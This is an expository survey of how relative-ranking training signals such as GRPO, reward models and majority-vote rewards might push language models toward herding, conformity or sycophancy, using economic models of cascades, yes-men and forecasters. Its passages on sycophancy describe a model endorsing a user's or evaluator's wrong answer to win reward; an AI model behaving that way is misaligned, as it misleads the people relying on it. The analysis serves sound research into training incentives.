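# Conformity and herding induced by relative-ranking training signals in learned systems

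## Relative-ranking signals and the kinds of agreement they could reward

A relative-ranking signal is a training reward that depends on how an output compares with other outputs rather than on a fixed scale. Developers use such signals to train a language model to answer questions well after it has learned to predict text. Suppose a developer asks a model "What is 17 × 24?" eight times. The model picks its words partly at random, so the answers differ. Three are 408, which is correct, and five are 398, which comes from a slip in the addition. The developer scores each answer, compares each score with the average of the eight, and adjusts the model to make answers that scored above the average more likely and those below it less likely. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) uses groups of eight for tasks such as summarization and chat.

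If a model's reward depends on how its answer ranks against others, training might push it to resemble the others or to say what the judge hopes to hear. People who compete on a ranking sometimes do both, and economists have models of when they do. Whether training has these effects on a model depends a good deal on what the comparison is based on, which the word "relative" does not specify.

A policy is the trained system viewed as a probability distribution over outputs for a given prompt; in the example, the policy gives 408 a probability of roughly three in eight. A reward is the number that training assigns to an output. The evaluator is the person, model or rule that decides which output is better. Since no person can read every output that training produces, developers often fit a reward model, a second model that learns from an evaluator's comparisons to score new outputs. Training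 a policy this way with human evaluators is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### From comparisons to a trained policy

For many requests nobody has an answer key. Relative judgements are then often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization*. To turn choices between pairs into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

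$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers to it, and $\succ$ means "wins against". The score of an answer is $r(x,y)$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point gives the higher-scored answer a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points gives it an 88% chance.

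As Lambert explains in *Reward Modeling*, the method assumes that every answer has a hidden strength and that the evaluator's choices are a noisy reflection of it. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting its scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only the differences between scores affect the predictions, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction, and a score of 7 means nothing alone. The formula also does not include the evaluator's reasons. If an evaluator prefers an answer because it flatters him, that preference raises the score just as a preference for accuracy would.

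A second formula turns scores into a training signal. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced the group-relative advantage as part of an algorithm with the name Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO):

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $G$ is the number of answers in the group, $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, and "std" is the standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards spread around their average. A positive $A_i$ makes the answer more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. In the example, with a reward of 1 for 408 and 0 for 398, the average is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so $A_i$ is +1.29 for each right answer and −0.77 for each wrong one.

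The algorithm that GRPO replaced needed an extra network, about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. *DeepSeekMath* adds that the method suits reward models well, since they learn from comparisons between answers to the same question.

The formula is still in use. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) explains that when every answer in a group earns the same reward, whether all are right or all are wrong, each reward equals the group average, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the comparison. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that under right-or-wrong scoring, the formula also gives all correct answers in a group the same advantage, however much they differ.

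Choi and colleagues use a stricter kind of relative signal, which keeps only the order of the rewards and spaces the advantages evenly from +2 for the best answer to −2 for the worst. They illustrate this with five rewards: 3.0, 0.1, 0.0, −0.1 and −1.0. The group-relative formula gives the three middle answers similar advantages, between −0.20 and −0.33, while the rank-only version gives them +1, 0 and −1. Turning a near-tie into a clear order is desirable if the reward model is better at ordering answers than at measuring the distance between them, but not if the answers really are tied.

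The remaining formula describes where training ends up. Maximizing reward and nothing else has a degenerate solution: Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the best policy then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, or on the few that tie for first place. This happens even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for leaving the starting policy. They measure the departure by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities over the new policy's outputs, and is zero when nothing has changed. They multiply it by a weight $\beta$. The policy that does best under reward minus penalty is

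$$\pi_{\text{best}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the starting policy gave to answer $y$, $e$ is the base of the natural logarithm (about 2.718), and $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to one. In words: take the starting probability, multiply it by the exponential of the scaled reward, and rescale. If 408 starts at three in eight and earns one point more than 398, it ends at 62% when $\beta$ is 1 and at 97% when $\beta$ is 0.25. An answer that the starting policy never gives stays at zero under any reward.

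Optimization pressure is how strongly training or selection favours high-reward outputs over those the starting policy would typically produce. In the formula above, pressure rises as $\beta$ falls. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses $\beta$ for the inverse, so a larger $\beta$ there means more pressure. Best-of-$N$ selection applies pressure without any training. The developer draws $N$ answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, so a larger $N$ means more pressure.

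Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt changes neither the Bradley-Terry predictions nor the optimal policy. They also express the reward in terms of the policy, which lets them train the policy directly on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. A system can thus learn from a relative signal even when nobody computes a score. These results describe an ideal end point that practical algorithms, including GRPO, only approximate.

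### What the comparison rests on

None of these formulas specifies where the reward comes from. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that training on human preferences and training on checked answers share the same penalized objective and differ only in the source of the reward. The answers to questions about agreement depend almost entirely on that source, so it is useful to give three kinds of source separate letters.

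Signal (a) comes from an outside scorer, such as an answer key for arithmetic or a set of test cases for code. Each output is graded separately, and then only the differences within the group count. Signal (b) comes from an evaluator's opinion of which output is better, usually through a reward model. Signal (c) is a peer-agreement reward, which rewards an answer for matching those from other samples or other models, for instance by treating the group's most common answer as correct.

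One developer can use several of these signals. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a reasoning model with groups of sixteen answers per question. For mathematics and code, the reward came from rules, such as checking the final answer or running the program against tests, which is signal (a). For open-ended requests, it came from reward models, one of which learned helpfulness from 66,000 pairs of answers. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, scored each pair four times with the order of the answers shuffled, so this was signal (b) with a model instead of a human as the evaluator.

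Whether a signal belongs to (a) or (b) does not depend on whether a rule or a neural network computes it. The reward model in *DeepSeekMath* learned from labels that a correctness rule had produced, so its scores, errors aside, reflect correctness rather than anyone's preferences.

The eight answers to 17 × 24 show how much the three signals can differ under the same formula. The table gives each answer's group-relative advantage under each signal, first for the original group and then for a group in which six answers are 408 and two are 398. The evaluator in row (b) mistakenly treats 398 as correct.

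| Source of the reward | Three say 408, five say 398 | Six say 408, two say 398 |
|---|---|---|
| (a) an answer key | 408: +1.29; 398: −0.77 | 408: +0.58; 398: −1.73 |
| (b) an evaluator who believes 398 | 408: −1.29; 398: +0.77 | 408: −0.58; 398: +1.73 |
| (c) the group's commonest answer | 408: −1.29; 398: +0.77 | 408: +0.58; 398: −1.73 |

The majority reward matches the mistaken evaluator in the first group and the answer key in the second, and the only difference between the groups is the peers' answers. Under (a) and (b), the peers affect the size of an advantage, and with finer grading the same middling answer can score above the average of a weak group and below the average of a strong one. However, the peers can change which answer ranks higher only under (c).

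The optimum formula also takes the reward for each answer as fixed, but a majority reward changes as training changes the policy. This matters for lock-in, the point at which training has concentrated a policy on one answer that it no longer leaves. Suppose the policy now answers 398 nearly always, and the correct answer, 408, appears once in a group of eight. A reward based on an answer key gives 408 an advantage of +2.65, which pushes the policy strongly toward it, while the majority reward gives it −2.65, which pushes the policy away from it just as strongly.

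### Agreement and its several causes

After training, an observer may find that outputs agree more than they did. Quite different things can produce that.

If ten models all answer 408 because each worked it out correctly, they are not herding. *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) uses the term "spurious herding" for cases where groups with similar problems and similar information make similar decisions, as when investors all sell shares because interest rates have risen. Ten models that all answer 398 because they learned from the same faulty textbook are not herding either. They have a shared error, meaning a mistake with a common origin, and each could have made it without the others. Bikhchandani and Sharma warn that it may be impossible to tell spurious from intentional herding in market data, because so many factors affect an investment decision.

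Herding proper is convergence by many agents or samples on one answer that loses their private signals. A private signal is evidence about the truth that one agent has and the others lack. Imagine ten copies of a model, each of which reads a different witness statement and names a culprit. If training has favoured the best-known suspect so heavily that every copy names him whatever its statement contains, the copies have converged and the evidence in the statements goes unused. Bikhchandani and Sharma would not call this herding, because no copy has seen another's answer, and in their definition an investor herds only if learning of other people's decisions changes her own. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) uses the word more loosely, for any case in which all agents behave alike from some point on, even if they have pooled their evidence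 perfectly and are right. The definition should include the loss of information because that loss makes herding a defect.

Conformity means moving an answer toward one that others gave because they gave it. For example, a model conforms if it switches from 408, the correct answer, to 398 because it read that another model answered 398. The rest of the group's answers may remain as scattered as before.

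An information cascade is a sequence in which each agent rationally copies its predecessors and ignores its own signal. The idea goes back to *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch. Suppose a diner's guidebook slightly favours one restaurant, but she sees two earlier diners choose the place next door, assumes they probably had their reasons, and follows them. If she is the last customer of the evening, there has been a cascade of one person and no herd. She need not be a conformist either, since she would go back to her guidebook if she learned that the other two had tossed coins. The 2021 survey defines the term more loosely, requiring only that an agent's best action not depend on her private information. Under that definition, a trader who stays out of a crowded market whatever her own research shows is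 in a cascade, even though she is doing the opposite of everyone before her. The narrower definition, which requires copying, is the relevant one for questions of agreement.

Sycophancy, which can occur without peers, means endorsing a user's or evaluator's stated or implied view despite reasons of accuracy or judgement not to. For example, a model that answers a multiplication problem with 408 when nobody offers a view might agree with a user who says the answer is 398. Shapira and colleagues sensibly exclude mistakes that the model would have made anyway, since those don't result from deferring to the user. They also note that other researchers extend the word to approval-seeking where no fact is at stake. A useful measure here is the reward tilt, which is the average reward of agreeing answers minus the average reward of correcting answers to the same prompt. If a reward model scores endorsements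 of 398 one point higher on average than corrections, the tilt on that prompt is 1.

Finally, diversity loss is a fall in the variety of a model's outputs for a prompt after training. It can happen even when every output is right. For example, a model that used three different methods to reach 408 may come to use only one, without copying another answer, catering to a particular person or losing evidence about the product. A right-or-wrong reward does nothing to prevent this, because it scores each method the same. The loss can still be harmful, and Korbak and colleagues point out that the spread of a model's outputs carries information about how uncertain it is.

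A relative-ranking signal may pull a system toward its peers' answers, toward the answer the evaluator expects, or both. Researchers can test for the first effect by changing the peers' answers while keeping the evaluator fixed, then checking whether the favoured answer changes with them. They can test for the second by changing what the evaluator believes while keeping the peers' answers fixed.

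## When relative evaluation makes people herd, and when it makes them differ

Economists modeled how people respond to their peers' choices and to their evaluator's opinion well before developers trained language models on comparisons. Five of these economic models are useful here. Each assumes that people pursue their own interest and reason correctly from what they know, then derives how a group of them would behave. Some of the assumptions may fail for learned systems, especially the assumption that every agent has a private signal. The economic models are still the clearest account of which features of an evaluation make people herd and which make them differ.

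### Copying others who may know better

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) illustrates herding with 100 people who choose between two neighbouring restaurants. Everyone initially believes that restaurant A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A arrives first and chooses A. The second person infers that the first had a tip for A. That tip and her own tip for B cancel out, so she relies on the initial 51% belief and chooses A too. She would have chosen A with either tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. All 100 people end up at A, although their combined tips make it practically certain that B is better.

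If the second person had followed her own tip, the third would have learned that the first two tips conflicted, and her own tip for B would have led her to choose B. Everybody after her would have chosen B too. By joining the herd, the second person harms everyone behind her in the queue, which Banerjee calls a herd externality.

The 1992 model by Bikhchandani and colleagues lets us calculate how often such a herd is wrong. People decide one after another whether to adopt something, and adopting is equally likely to be right or wrong. Each person has a private signal that is correct with probability $p$ and sees what her predecessors did, but not their signals. If the evidence is evenly balanced, she tosses a coin.

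Suppose that $p$ is 70% and that adopting is right. The first person follows her signal. The second copies her if his signal agrees with her choice, and tosses a coin if it doesn't. The probability that both choose correctly is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × ½) = 0.595, and the probability that both choose wrongly is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × ½) = 0.195. In either case the third person copies them whatever her own signal is, because a contrary signal would only cancel the first person's, and the second person's signal probably matched his choice. Everyone after her reasons in the same way, so the cascade never ends. In the remaining 21% of cases the first two people disagree, their choices cancel, and the process starts again with the third.

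Since each restart has the same odds, the herd ends up wrong with probability

$$\frac{0.195}{0.195 + 0.595} \approx 0.247,$$

or about 25% of the time. A person who ignored everybody else would be wrong 30% of the time, so a queue of any length does only slightly better than one person alone. If just eleven people pooled their signals and went with the majority, they would be wrong about 8% of the time. With weaker signals the herd adds even less. Bikhchandani and Sharma give the figures for signals that are right 55% of the time: the herd is wrong in 43.4% of cases and a lone investor in 45%.

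Even when signals are barely better than a coin toss, there is a more than 99.9% chance that a cascade starts within the first ten people. The order of the signals also matters. If two people with good signals come first and two with bad signals follow, all four adopt, but if the order is reversed, all four refuse.

A cascade also breaks easily, because everyone in it knows that it rests on very little evidence. A small piece of public news can reverse it. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast this with conformity that society enforces by punishing deviants, which becomes harder to break the longer it lasts.

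Each person's payoff in this model depends only on whether their own choice is right, not on whether they agree with others or how their performance compares. The herd forms because people can see others' choices but not the evidence behind them, and a choice between two options is too coarse to convey that evidence.

A stock price can remove the second obstacle, as Bikhchandani and Sharma explain using a result by Avery and Zemsky. Suppose a share will turn out to be worth either +1 or −1, with equal probability, and signals are again right 70% of the time. The price starts at 0. The first investor buys, which reveals a good signal, so the price rises to 0.4. A second investor with a bad signal now values the share at 0 and does not buy, while one with a good signal values it at 0.69 and buys. The second investor's action therefore reveals the signal, and no cascade begins. Herding can return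 if traders are also unsure how well informed the others are, because they may then mistake poorly informed traders for well-informed ones. Banerjee's remedy is to hide information. Before people know their places in the queue, they may all agree that the first few should choose without seeing one another's choices.

### Reputation and the safety of a shared mistake

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) models managers who care more about whether the labour market thinks they are able than about whether an investment pays off. Some managers are able and some are not, and no manager knows which kind she is. Able managers all receive the same informative signal about an investment, while the others receive noise. One manager decides whether to invest, a second sees that decision and makes her own, and later everyone learns how the investment turned out.

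Suppose half of all managers are able, and good and bad investments are equally likely. If the second manager visibly contradicts the first, the chance that she is able falls on average to one in three, because two able managers would never disagree. If she copies, employers who expect copying learn nothing about her, and the chance stays at one half. She therefore copies even when her own signal points the other way. If both then fail, employers can blame an unlucky signal that able managers would also have received.

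Scharfstein and Stein held that this kind of herding requires able managers to make correlated errors. Ottaviani and Sørensen's 2000 comment on their paper, *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that it generally doesn't. In the simplest version of the model, correlated errors are necessary only when good and bad investments are exactly equally likely beforehand.

To see why, suppose instead that signals are independent, that an average manager's signal is right 70% of the time, and that the investment has a 60% chance of being good. Able managers are right more often, so a manager who wants to look able wants her decision to prove right. If the first manager gets a bad signal, she puts the chance of a good investment at 39% and declines, so employers and colleagues can infer her signal from her decision. Now suppose the first manager invests and the second gets a bad signal. The two signals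 cancel and the chance returns to 60%, so investing is more likely to make the second manager look able. She therefore invests regardless of her signal. The reasoning is the same as in the cascade, with reputation in place of profit. She needs correlated errors to tip her toward copying only if the starting chance is exactly 50%, where she would otherwise be indifferent.

Ottaviani and Sørensen also describe situations in which herding requires correlation between able managers' signals. If two managers face unrelated investments, the second learns nothing useful from the first, so without that correlation she would have no reason to imitate.

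Managers who know something about their own ability may do the opposite of herding. In the example with correlated signals and half of managers able, copying is no longer the outcome once the more promising managers have private reason to believe that their chance of being able is above two in three. These managers contradict the first manager when their signals differ from hers, and some less promising managers then contradict her without good reason, to pass as promising. Ottaviani and Sørensen call this "antiherding", and it also wastes information. Kim and Ryu, in *Yes-Men and No-Men*, find a similar motive in organizations, where a person who alone knows how accurate his information is may try to show his ability by defying an instruction.

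### The industry standard as the safer choice

Zwiebel (1995), in *Corporate Conservatism and Relative Compensation*, studied managers whose employers judge them by comparing their results with those of other managers. Each manager knows more about her own ability than the market does, and can use either the industry's standard method or an innovation. The innovation is better in that it is at least as likely as the standard method to reach any given level of profit. Most managers may nevertheless stay with the standard.

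Managers who use the same method share much of the same luck, so comparing them with one another removes the effect of a bad year for the whole industry. The market has a less accurate benchmark for judging the ability of a manager who tries a new method. Whether she minds depends on what happens to her when her results are poor. In Zwiebel's model, pay drops abruptly at low performance, as it does when an employer fires somebody.

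A made-up example, much simpler than Zwiebel's model, shows which managers deviate from the standard method. Suppose an employer fires any manager whose measured performance falls below zero. Measured performance is ability plus luck, and using the innovation adds half a point. Luck has a standard deviation of 2 under either method, but comparison with rivals reduces it to 1 for managers who use the standard method.

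| Manager's ability | Chance of dismissal with the standard | Chance of dismissal with the innovation |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (low) | 84% | 60% |
| +1 (average) | 16% | 23% |
| +6 (very high) | practically 0% | 0.06% |

The average manager is safer with the standard method, although the innovation would improve her results. The weak manager prefers the innovation because an inaccurate measurement is her best hope. The very able manager is in almost no danger with either method, so she can take the innovation's extra half point. This matches Zwiebel's finding that managers of very high and very low ability are more likely than average managers to adopt superior innovations.

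Relative evaluation causes the conformity in this example, which makes it the best case for the suspicion that ranking makes people behave alike. It does so by making one method easier to measure, but the same comparison leaves those at the two ends of the range free to deviate. No one in the example copies a rival because the rival might know something. Bikhchandani and Sharma describe a related model by Maug and Naik, in which a fund manager's pay rises with her own returns and falls with those of a benchmark investor. She moves her portfolio toward the benchmark both because the benchmark investor may be better informed and because matching him protects her pay.

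### Guessing what the boss thinks

In many jobs, nobody learns the right answer in time to base pay on it. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, examined firms that rely on a supervisor's subjective evaluation instead. The supervisor wants to reward the worker for putting effort into an investigation, but she can check the worker's report only against her own opinion, so she rewards reports that come close to it. A worker who can find out what she thinks then has a reason to repeat her opinion back to her.

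This simplified example uses numbers that do not come from Prendergast's paper. A boss wants to know some quantity $x$, such as the best price for a product. The worker's research gives him a signal $s$, which equals $x$ plus an error with variance 1. The boss has an opinion $b$, which equals $x$ plus an error with variance 4, so she is less well informed than the worker. The worker also has a hint $h$ of her opinion, perhaps from a remark in a meeting. The hint equals $b$ plus an error with variance 1. All the errors are independent, and both people have a flat prior, meaning they have no idea what $x$ might be apart from this evidence. The worker's pay falls as the squared distance between his report and the boss's opinion grows.

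To maximize his pay, the worker reports his best guess of $b$. The hint misses $b$ by an error of variance 1. His own signal misses it by an error of variance 1 + 4 = 5, because both his mistakes and the boss's separate the two. The best guess weights each piece of evidence by the inverse of its variance, which gives the hint five times the weight of the signal. If he wanted to estimate the truth, the proportions would be reversed, since his signal misses $x$ by a variance of 1 and the hint misses it by 4 + 1 = 5:

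$$\text{best-paid report} = \tfrac{1}{6}s + \tfrac{5}{6}h, \qquad \text{best estimate of } x = \tfrac{5}{6}s + \tfrac{1}{6}h$$

If his research points to a price of 10 and the hint suggests that the boss has 16 in mind, the evidence supports 11, but he reports 15.

The yes-man's report mostly repeats the boss's own opinion, so she loses most of the benefit of hiring him. Her opinion alone has an error variance of 4. Combining it with an honest report of $s$ would reduce the variance to 0.8, but combining it with the yes-man's report reduces it only to about 3.5, even if she knows exactly how he weights his evidence.

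Without the hint, the worker's best guess of the boss's opinion is his own signal, so he reports it honestly. Paying for closeness even encourages him to work harder, because more accurate research brings him closer to her opinion on average. Conformity therefore requires pay to depend on an opinion that the worker can find out. The opinion must also be fallible, because if the boss knew $x$ exactly, the best-paid report would be the same as the best estimate, with half the weight on the hint.

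Prendergast finds that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay, accepting less effort in return for honesty. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) show in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that the firm doesn't have to choose, because an optimally designed contract can induce the worker both to work hard and to report truthfully. The yes-man problem therefore depends on the payment scheme and is not inherent in judging people by opinion.

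The Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men* points out that a boss in the position Prendergast describes should hide her view until the last moment, yet real bosses with yes-men usually make theirs plain. It suggests they do so because their own superiors judge them partly by whether their subordinates agree with them. If so, the pressure to conform can pass down several levels of an organization where people at each level have only others' opinions to go by.

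Competition between workers does not necessarily prevent this. In *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, Nyman and Cummins (2007) analysed employees who compete for a promotion that depends on their rank. The employees agree too much with their supervisor's preconceptions when these are strong and little information arrives afterwards. Among other remedies, Nyman and Cummins propose having a committee evaluate the employees, so that any one supervisor's opinion counts for less.

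### Forecasters with a reputation and forecasters in a contest

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) analyze two ways of judging forecasters in the same statistical setting in *The strategy of professional forecasting*. Many forecasters predict a number, such as next year's economic growth. They share an expectation, the prior mean, and each has a private signal. They publish simultaneously, so none can copy another, and everyone later learns the true figure.

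Suppose the common expectation is 2%, one forecaster's signal is 6%, and the two are equally reliable. Her honest forecast is then 4%. In the table, $\tau$ is the precision (one divided by the variance) of the signal, and $\nu$ is the precision of the common expectation.

| How the forecaster earns her reward | Weight on her own signal | Weight when $\tau = \nu$ | Her forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
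| Absolute accuracy | $\tau/(\tau+\nu)$ | 0.50 | 4.0% |
| Reputation, with a market that expects honesty | $\big(\tau/(\tau+\nu)\big)^2$ | 0.25 | 3.0% |
| Winner-take-all contest | $\big(\sqrt{\tau^2+4\nu\tau}-\tau\big)/2\nu$ | 0.62 | 4.5% |

A forecaster who wants a reputation for good information wants the market to believe that her signal was close to the truth. If she publishes 4%, a market that expects honesty will infer that her signal was 6%. She expects growth of 4%, so she would rather have the market think that her signal was 4%. An honest forecaster with a 4% signal would publish 3%, so she publishes 3%. Her forecast moves toward the common expectation even though she has seen nobody else's forecast and has no supervisor to please.

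Once a naive market learns to expect shading, it corrects for it, and the shading no longer fools anyone. Forecasters still don't report honestly, because a market that could work out each forecaster's exact signal would give her the same reason to misreport it. In equilibrium, where everyone's expectations about everyone else are correct, forecasts are therefore vague. In one such equilibrium, forecasters say only "high" or "low". If the common expectation and the signal each have a standard deviation of two percentage points, "high" amounts to a forecast of about 3.1%, whether the forecaster's signal was 2.5% or 6%. These forecasts are not biased toward the common expectation, but they omit much of the forecasters' private information.

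In the contest, the forecaster closest to the true figure wins, and those who tie share the prize. The honest forecast of 4% is the most likely to be exactly right. But a bell curve is nearly flat near its peak, so a forecast slightly further from 2% is almost as likely to be right. It would also leave noticeably fewer rivals to share the prize with, since most of them cluster around 2%. Each forecaster therefore puts more weight on her own signal than an honest forecast would, and the forecasts spread out too far. A reader who knows the contest's rules can still calculate each forecaster's signal from her forecast. Forecasters with no private information also spread out, choosing plausible values in the same proportions as the common prior distribution.

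Both distortions depend on the shared expectation. Without it, a forecaster concerned for her reputation has nothing to move her forecast toward, and a competitor has no crowd to avoid. Both distortions also disappear if the market commits in advance to judging each forecaster only by the size of her error. As in the model of investment managers, reputation can have the opposite effect when forecasters know their own ability, because those who know they are good have a reason to exaggerate.

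The evidence on real forecasters is mixed. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite work by Zitzewitz and by Bernhardt and colleagues in which unusually high forecasts tended to be too high, as the contest model predicts. They also cite Lamont's finding that older forecasters deviate more from the consensus, which economists take as indirect evidence that reputation matters. Bikhchandani and Sharma report that most empirical studies of herding in financial markets measure whether decisions cluster but don't test any particular model of why. The models are better evidence of what an incentive could do than of how often people respond to it that way.

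### Why ranking alone does not imply herding

The forecasting contest and the promotion tournament both rank people and reward whoever comes top, but forecasters move away from each other's predictions while employees move toward their supervisor's view. The forecasters' ranking depends on a fact that nobody can influence, and they are least likely to win if they say what everyone else says. The employees' ranking depends heavily on what their supervisor already believes. Cascades produce herding without any ranking. Ranking is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for herding, and its effect depends on what it measures and on what people can see when they act.

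Learning the truth later helps only if it determines the reward in the right way. Forecasters who care about their reputations may still shade or blur their forecasts when the true figure will be revealed, because the market uses that figure to estimate their talent. Secrecy also helps only in some cases. Hiding the boss's opinion makes the worker honest, and people who cannot see earlier choices cannot start a cascade, but forecasters who publish simultaneously can still move toward an expectation they all share. How much a group can lose by conforming depends on its members' private signals, since people who have none may still agree but have no evidence to hide.

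| Setting | Does the truth come out later? | What brings the reward | Can the agent see others' views? | Does it hold a private signal? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | Yes, but too late to help those who choose | Being right | Yes, earlier choices | Yes | Herding, wrong about 25% of the time with 70% signals |
| Managers with a reputation | Yes | Looking able, which can favour being near a predecessor | Yes, earlier decisions | Yes, of unknown quality | Herding, unless managers know enough about their own ability |
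| Managers whom the market compares with rivals | Yes, as results | Avoiding a poor relative result | They know the industry standard | Yes, about their own ability | Average managers keep to the standard; the best and worst deviate more |
| Worker and boss | No | Being near the boss's opinion | Yes, through a hint | Yes | Report leans toward the boss; honest without the hint |
| Promotion tournament | Little further information arrives | Being best under a supervisor with a strong prior opinion | Yes, the supervisor's | Yes | Too much agreement with the supervisor |
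| Forecasters with a reputation | Yes | Looking well informed | No, but they share an expectation | Yes | Shading toward the expectation if the market expects honesty; otherwise vagueness |
| Winner-take-all forecasting contest | Yes | Being closest to the truth | No, but they share an expectation | Yes | Too much differentiation |
| Forecasters paid for absolute accuracy | Yes | Being near the truth | No, but they share an expectation | Yes | Honest forecasts |

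## What a private signal is in a learned system

The agents in these economic models all have private signals that herding can waste. It is less obvious whether a language model in training has any. Ottaviani and Sørensen set out the models' other assumptions in their comparison of cascades with reputational herding. In the cascade model, the signals are independent given the truth, so one agent's misleading signal doesn't make another agent's signal more likely to mislead. Agents see earlier decisions before they make their own, and they decide with a payoff in mind, either profit or reputation. In the reputational model, the managers have evidence that the investors who employ them lack.

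Eight answers that one model gives to "What is 17 × 24?" meet almost none of these conditions.

### Eight samples with one source of knowledge

The same weights produce all eight answers from the same prompt, so anything the model has learned about multiplication is available to each of them. Only the sampling noise, the random draws that pick one word over another, is specific to each answer. Similarly, an employee who answers the same question eight times and rolls a die whenever he is undecided may give different answers without having done any new research.

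Whether two samples are independent depends on what the observer already knows. Someone who knows the policy gives 398 a probability of five in eight learns nothing about the second sample from the first, so the samples are independent given the weights and the prompt. For someone who knows only that the right answer is 408, a first answer of 398 suggests that the model tends to make this mistake, so a second 398 becomes more likely. The samples therefore do not meet the cascade model's assumption that signals are independent given the truth.

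In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models to Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that may be very large or very small. They measured each error in powers of ten and split it into the model's average error on that question, which all its samples share, and a remainder specific to that sample. The remainders were practically uncorrelated, with correlations between −0.010 and +0.032. But for the median model, the shared part accounted for about 91% of the variance in errors across questions.

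Averaging cancels only the remainders. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent answers that would be as informative as $N$ correlated ones:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of two samples, taken across questions. With $\rho$ at 0.906, thirty samples are equivalent to 1.10 independent ones. The error of a team of thirty samples was a median of 1.7% lower than that of a single sample. If the models had no shared error on any question, the reduction would have been between 74% and 79%.

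Three rounds of debate between samples of the same model reduced the spread of their answers by 93% but left their shared error almost unchanged. Samples that revised their answers without seeing any others improved at least as much as those that debated. We would expect this if the samples had no private evidence to exchange.

### A vote of 1,001

People trust large votes because of the Condorcet jury theorem, under which the majority is almost certain to be right if there are enough voters. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the theorem's conditions: the voters choose between two options, they are equally competent, each is more likely to be right than wrong, and they vote independently.

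Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions. On 60% of them it gives the right answer with probability 0.7, and on the other 40% with probability 0.3. Its average accuracy is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. If 1,001 independent voters were each right 54% of the time, about 541 would be right on a typical question, with a standard deviation of about 16. The majority would be wrong only if the number of right answers fell about two and a half standard deviations below 541, so the vote would be right about 99% of the time.

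If we instead take 1,001 samples from the model, about 701 are right on a question of the first kind and about 300 on a question of the second kind. The majority is practically always right on the first kind and wrong on the second, so the vote is right on about 60% of questions, and taking a million samples would not improve that.

In a second paper, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, prove the general result. As the number of samples grows, the accuracy of a vote approaches the share of questions on which the right answer is the model's most common answer. They also give the correlation between two samples' chances of being right, which depends only on how much the model's accuracy varies from question to question:

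$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_k)}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)} = \frac{0.0384}{0.2484} \approx 0.155$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of a right answer on question $k$, and $\bar p$ is its average over questions. By the formula for $N_{\text{eff}}$, the 1,001 samples are equivalent to about 6.4 independent voters. A majority vote of seven independent voters, each with an accuracy of 0.54, would be right 59% of the time, which is close to the 60% above. The match is partly luck, because the formula describes the variance of the vote, not its accuracy.

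*Odds Law* (2026) states when shared causes keep a vote's error rate above some minimum, however many voters are added. A majority vote among very many voters is wrong exactly as often as the shared causes push each voter's accuracy below one half. If they never do, correlation only slows the vote's convergence on the right answer, but if they do so often enough, voting is less accurate than asking a single voter. For example, a model that is right with probability 0.9 on 40% of questions and 0.4 on the rest has an average accuracy of 60%, but a majority vote over many of its samples is right on only 40%.

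### Influence through the weights

GRPO draws each sample in a group separately from the same prompt, so no sample is conditioned on another and a cascade cannot start within the group. One group can influence the next only through the weight update between training steps. If the update raises the probability of the correct answer, 408, from 0.375 to 0.45, the next group of eight will contain 3.6 correct answers on average instead of 3.

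This makes convergence in training different from a restaurant queue, where a diner who follows the crowd still has her own tip to return to. A policy that has moved toward 398 has no separate record of what it would have answered before. The closest thing to the diner's tip is the starting policy, and a majority reward can move the updated policy away from that starting point until the updated policy reaches lock-in.

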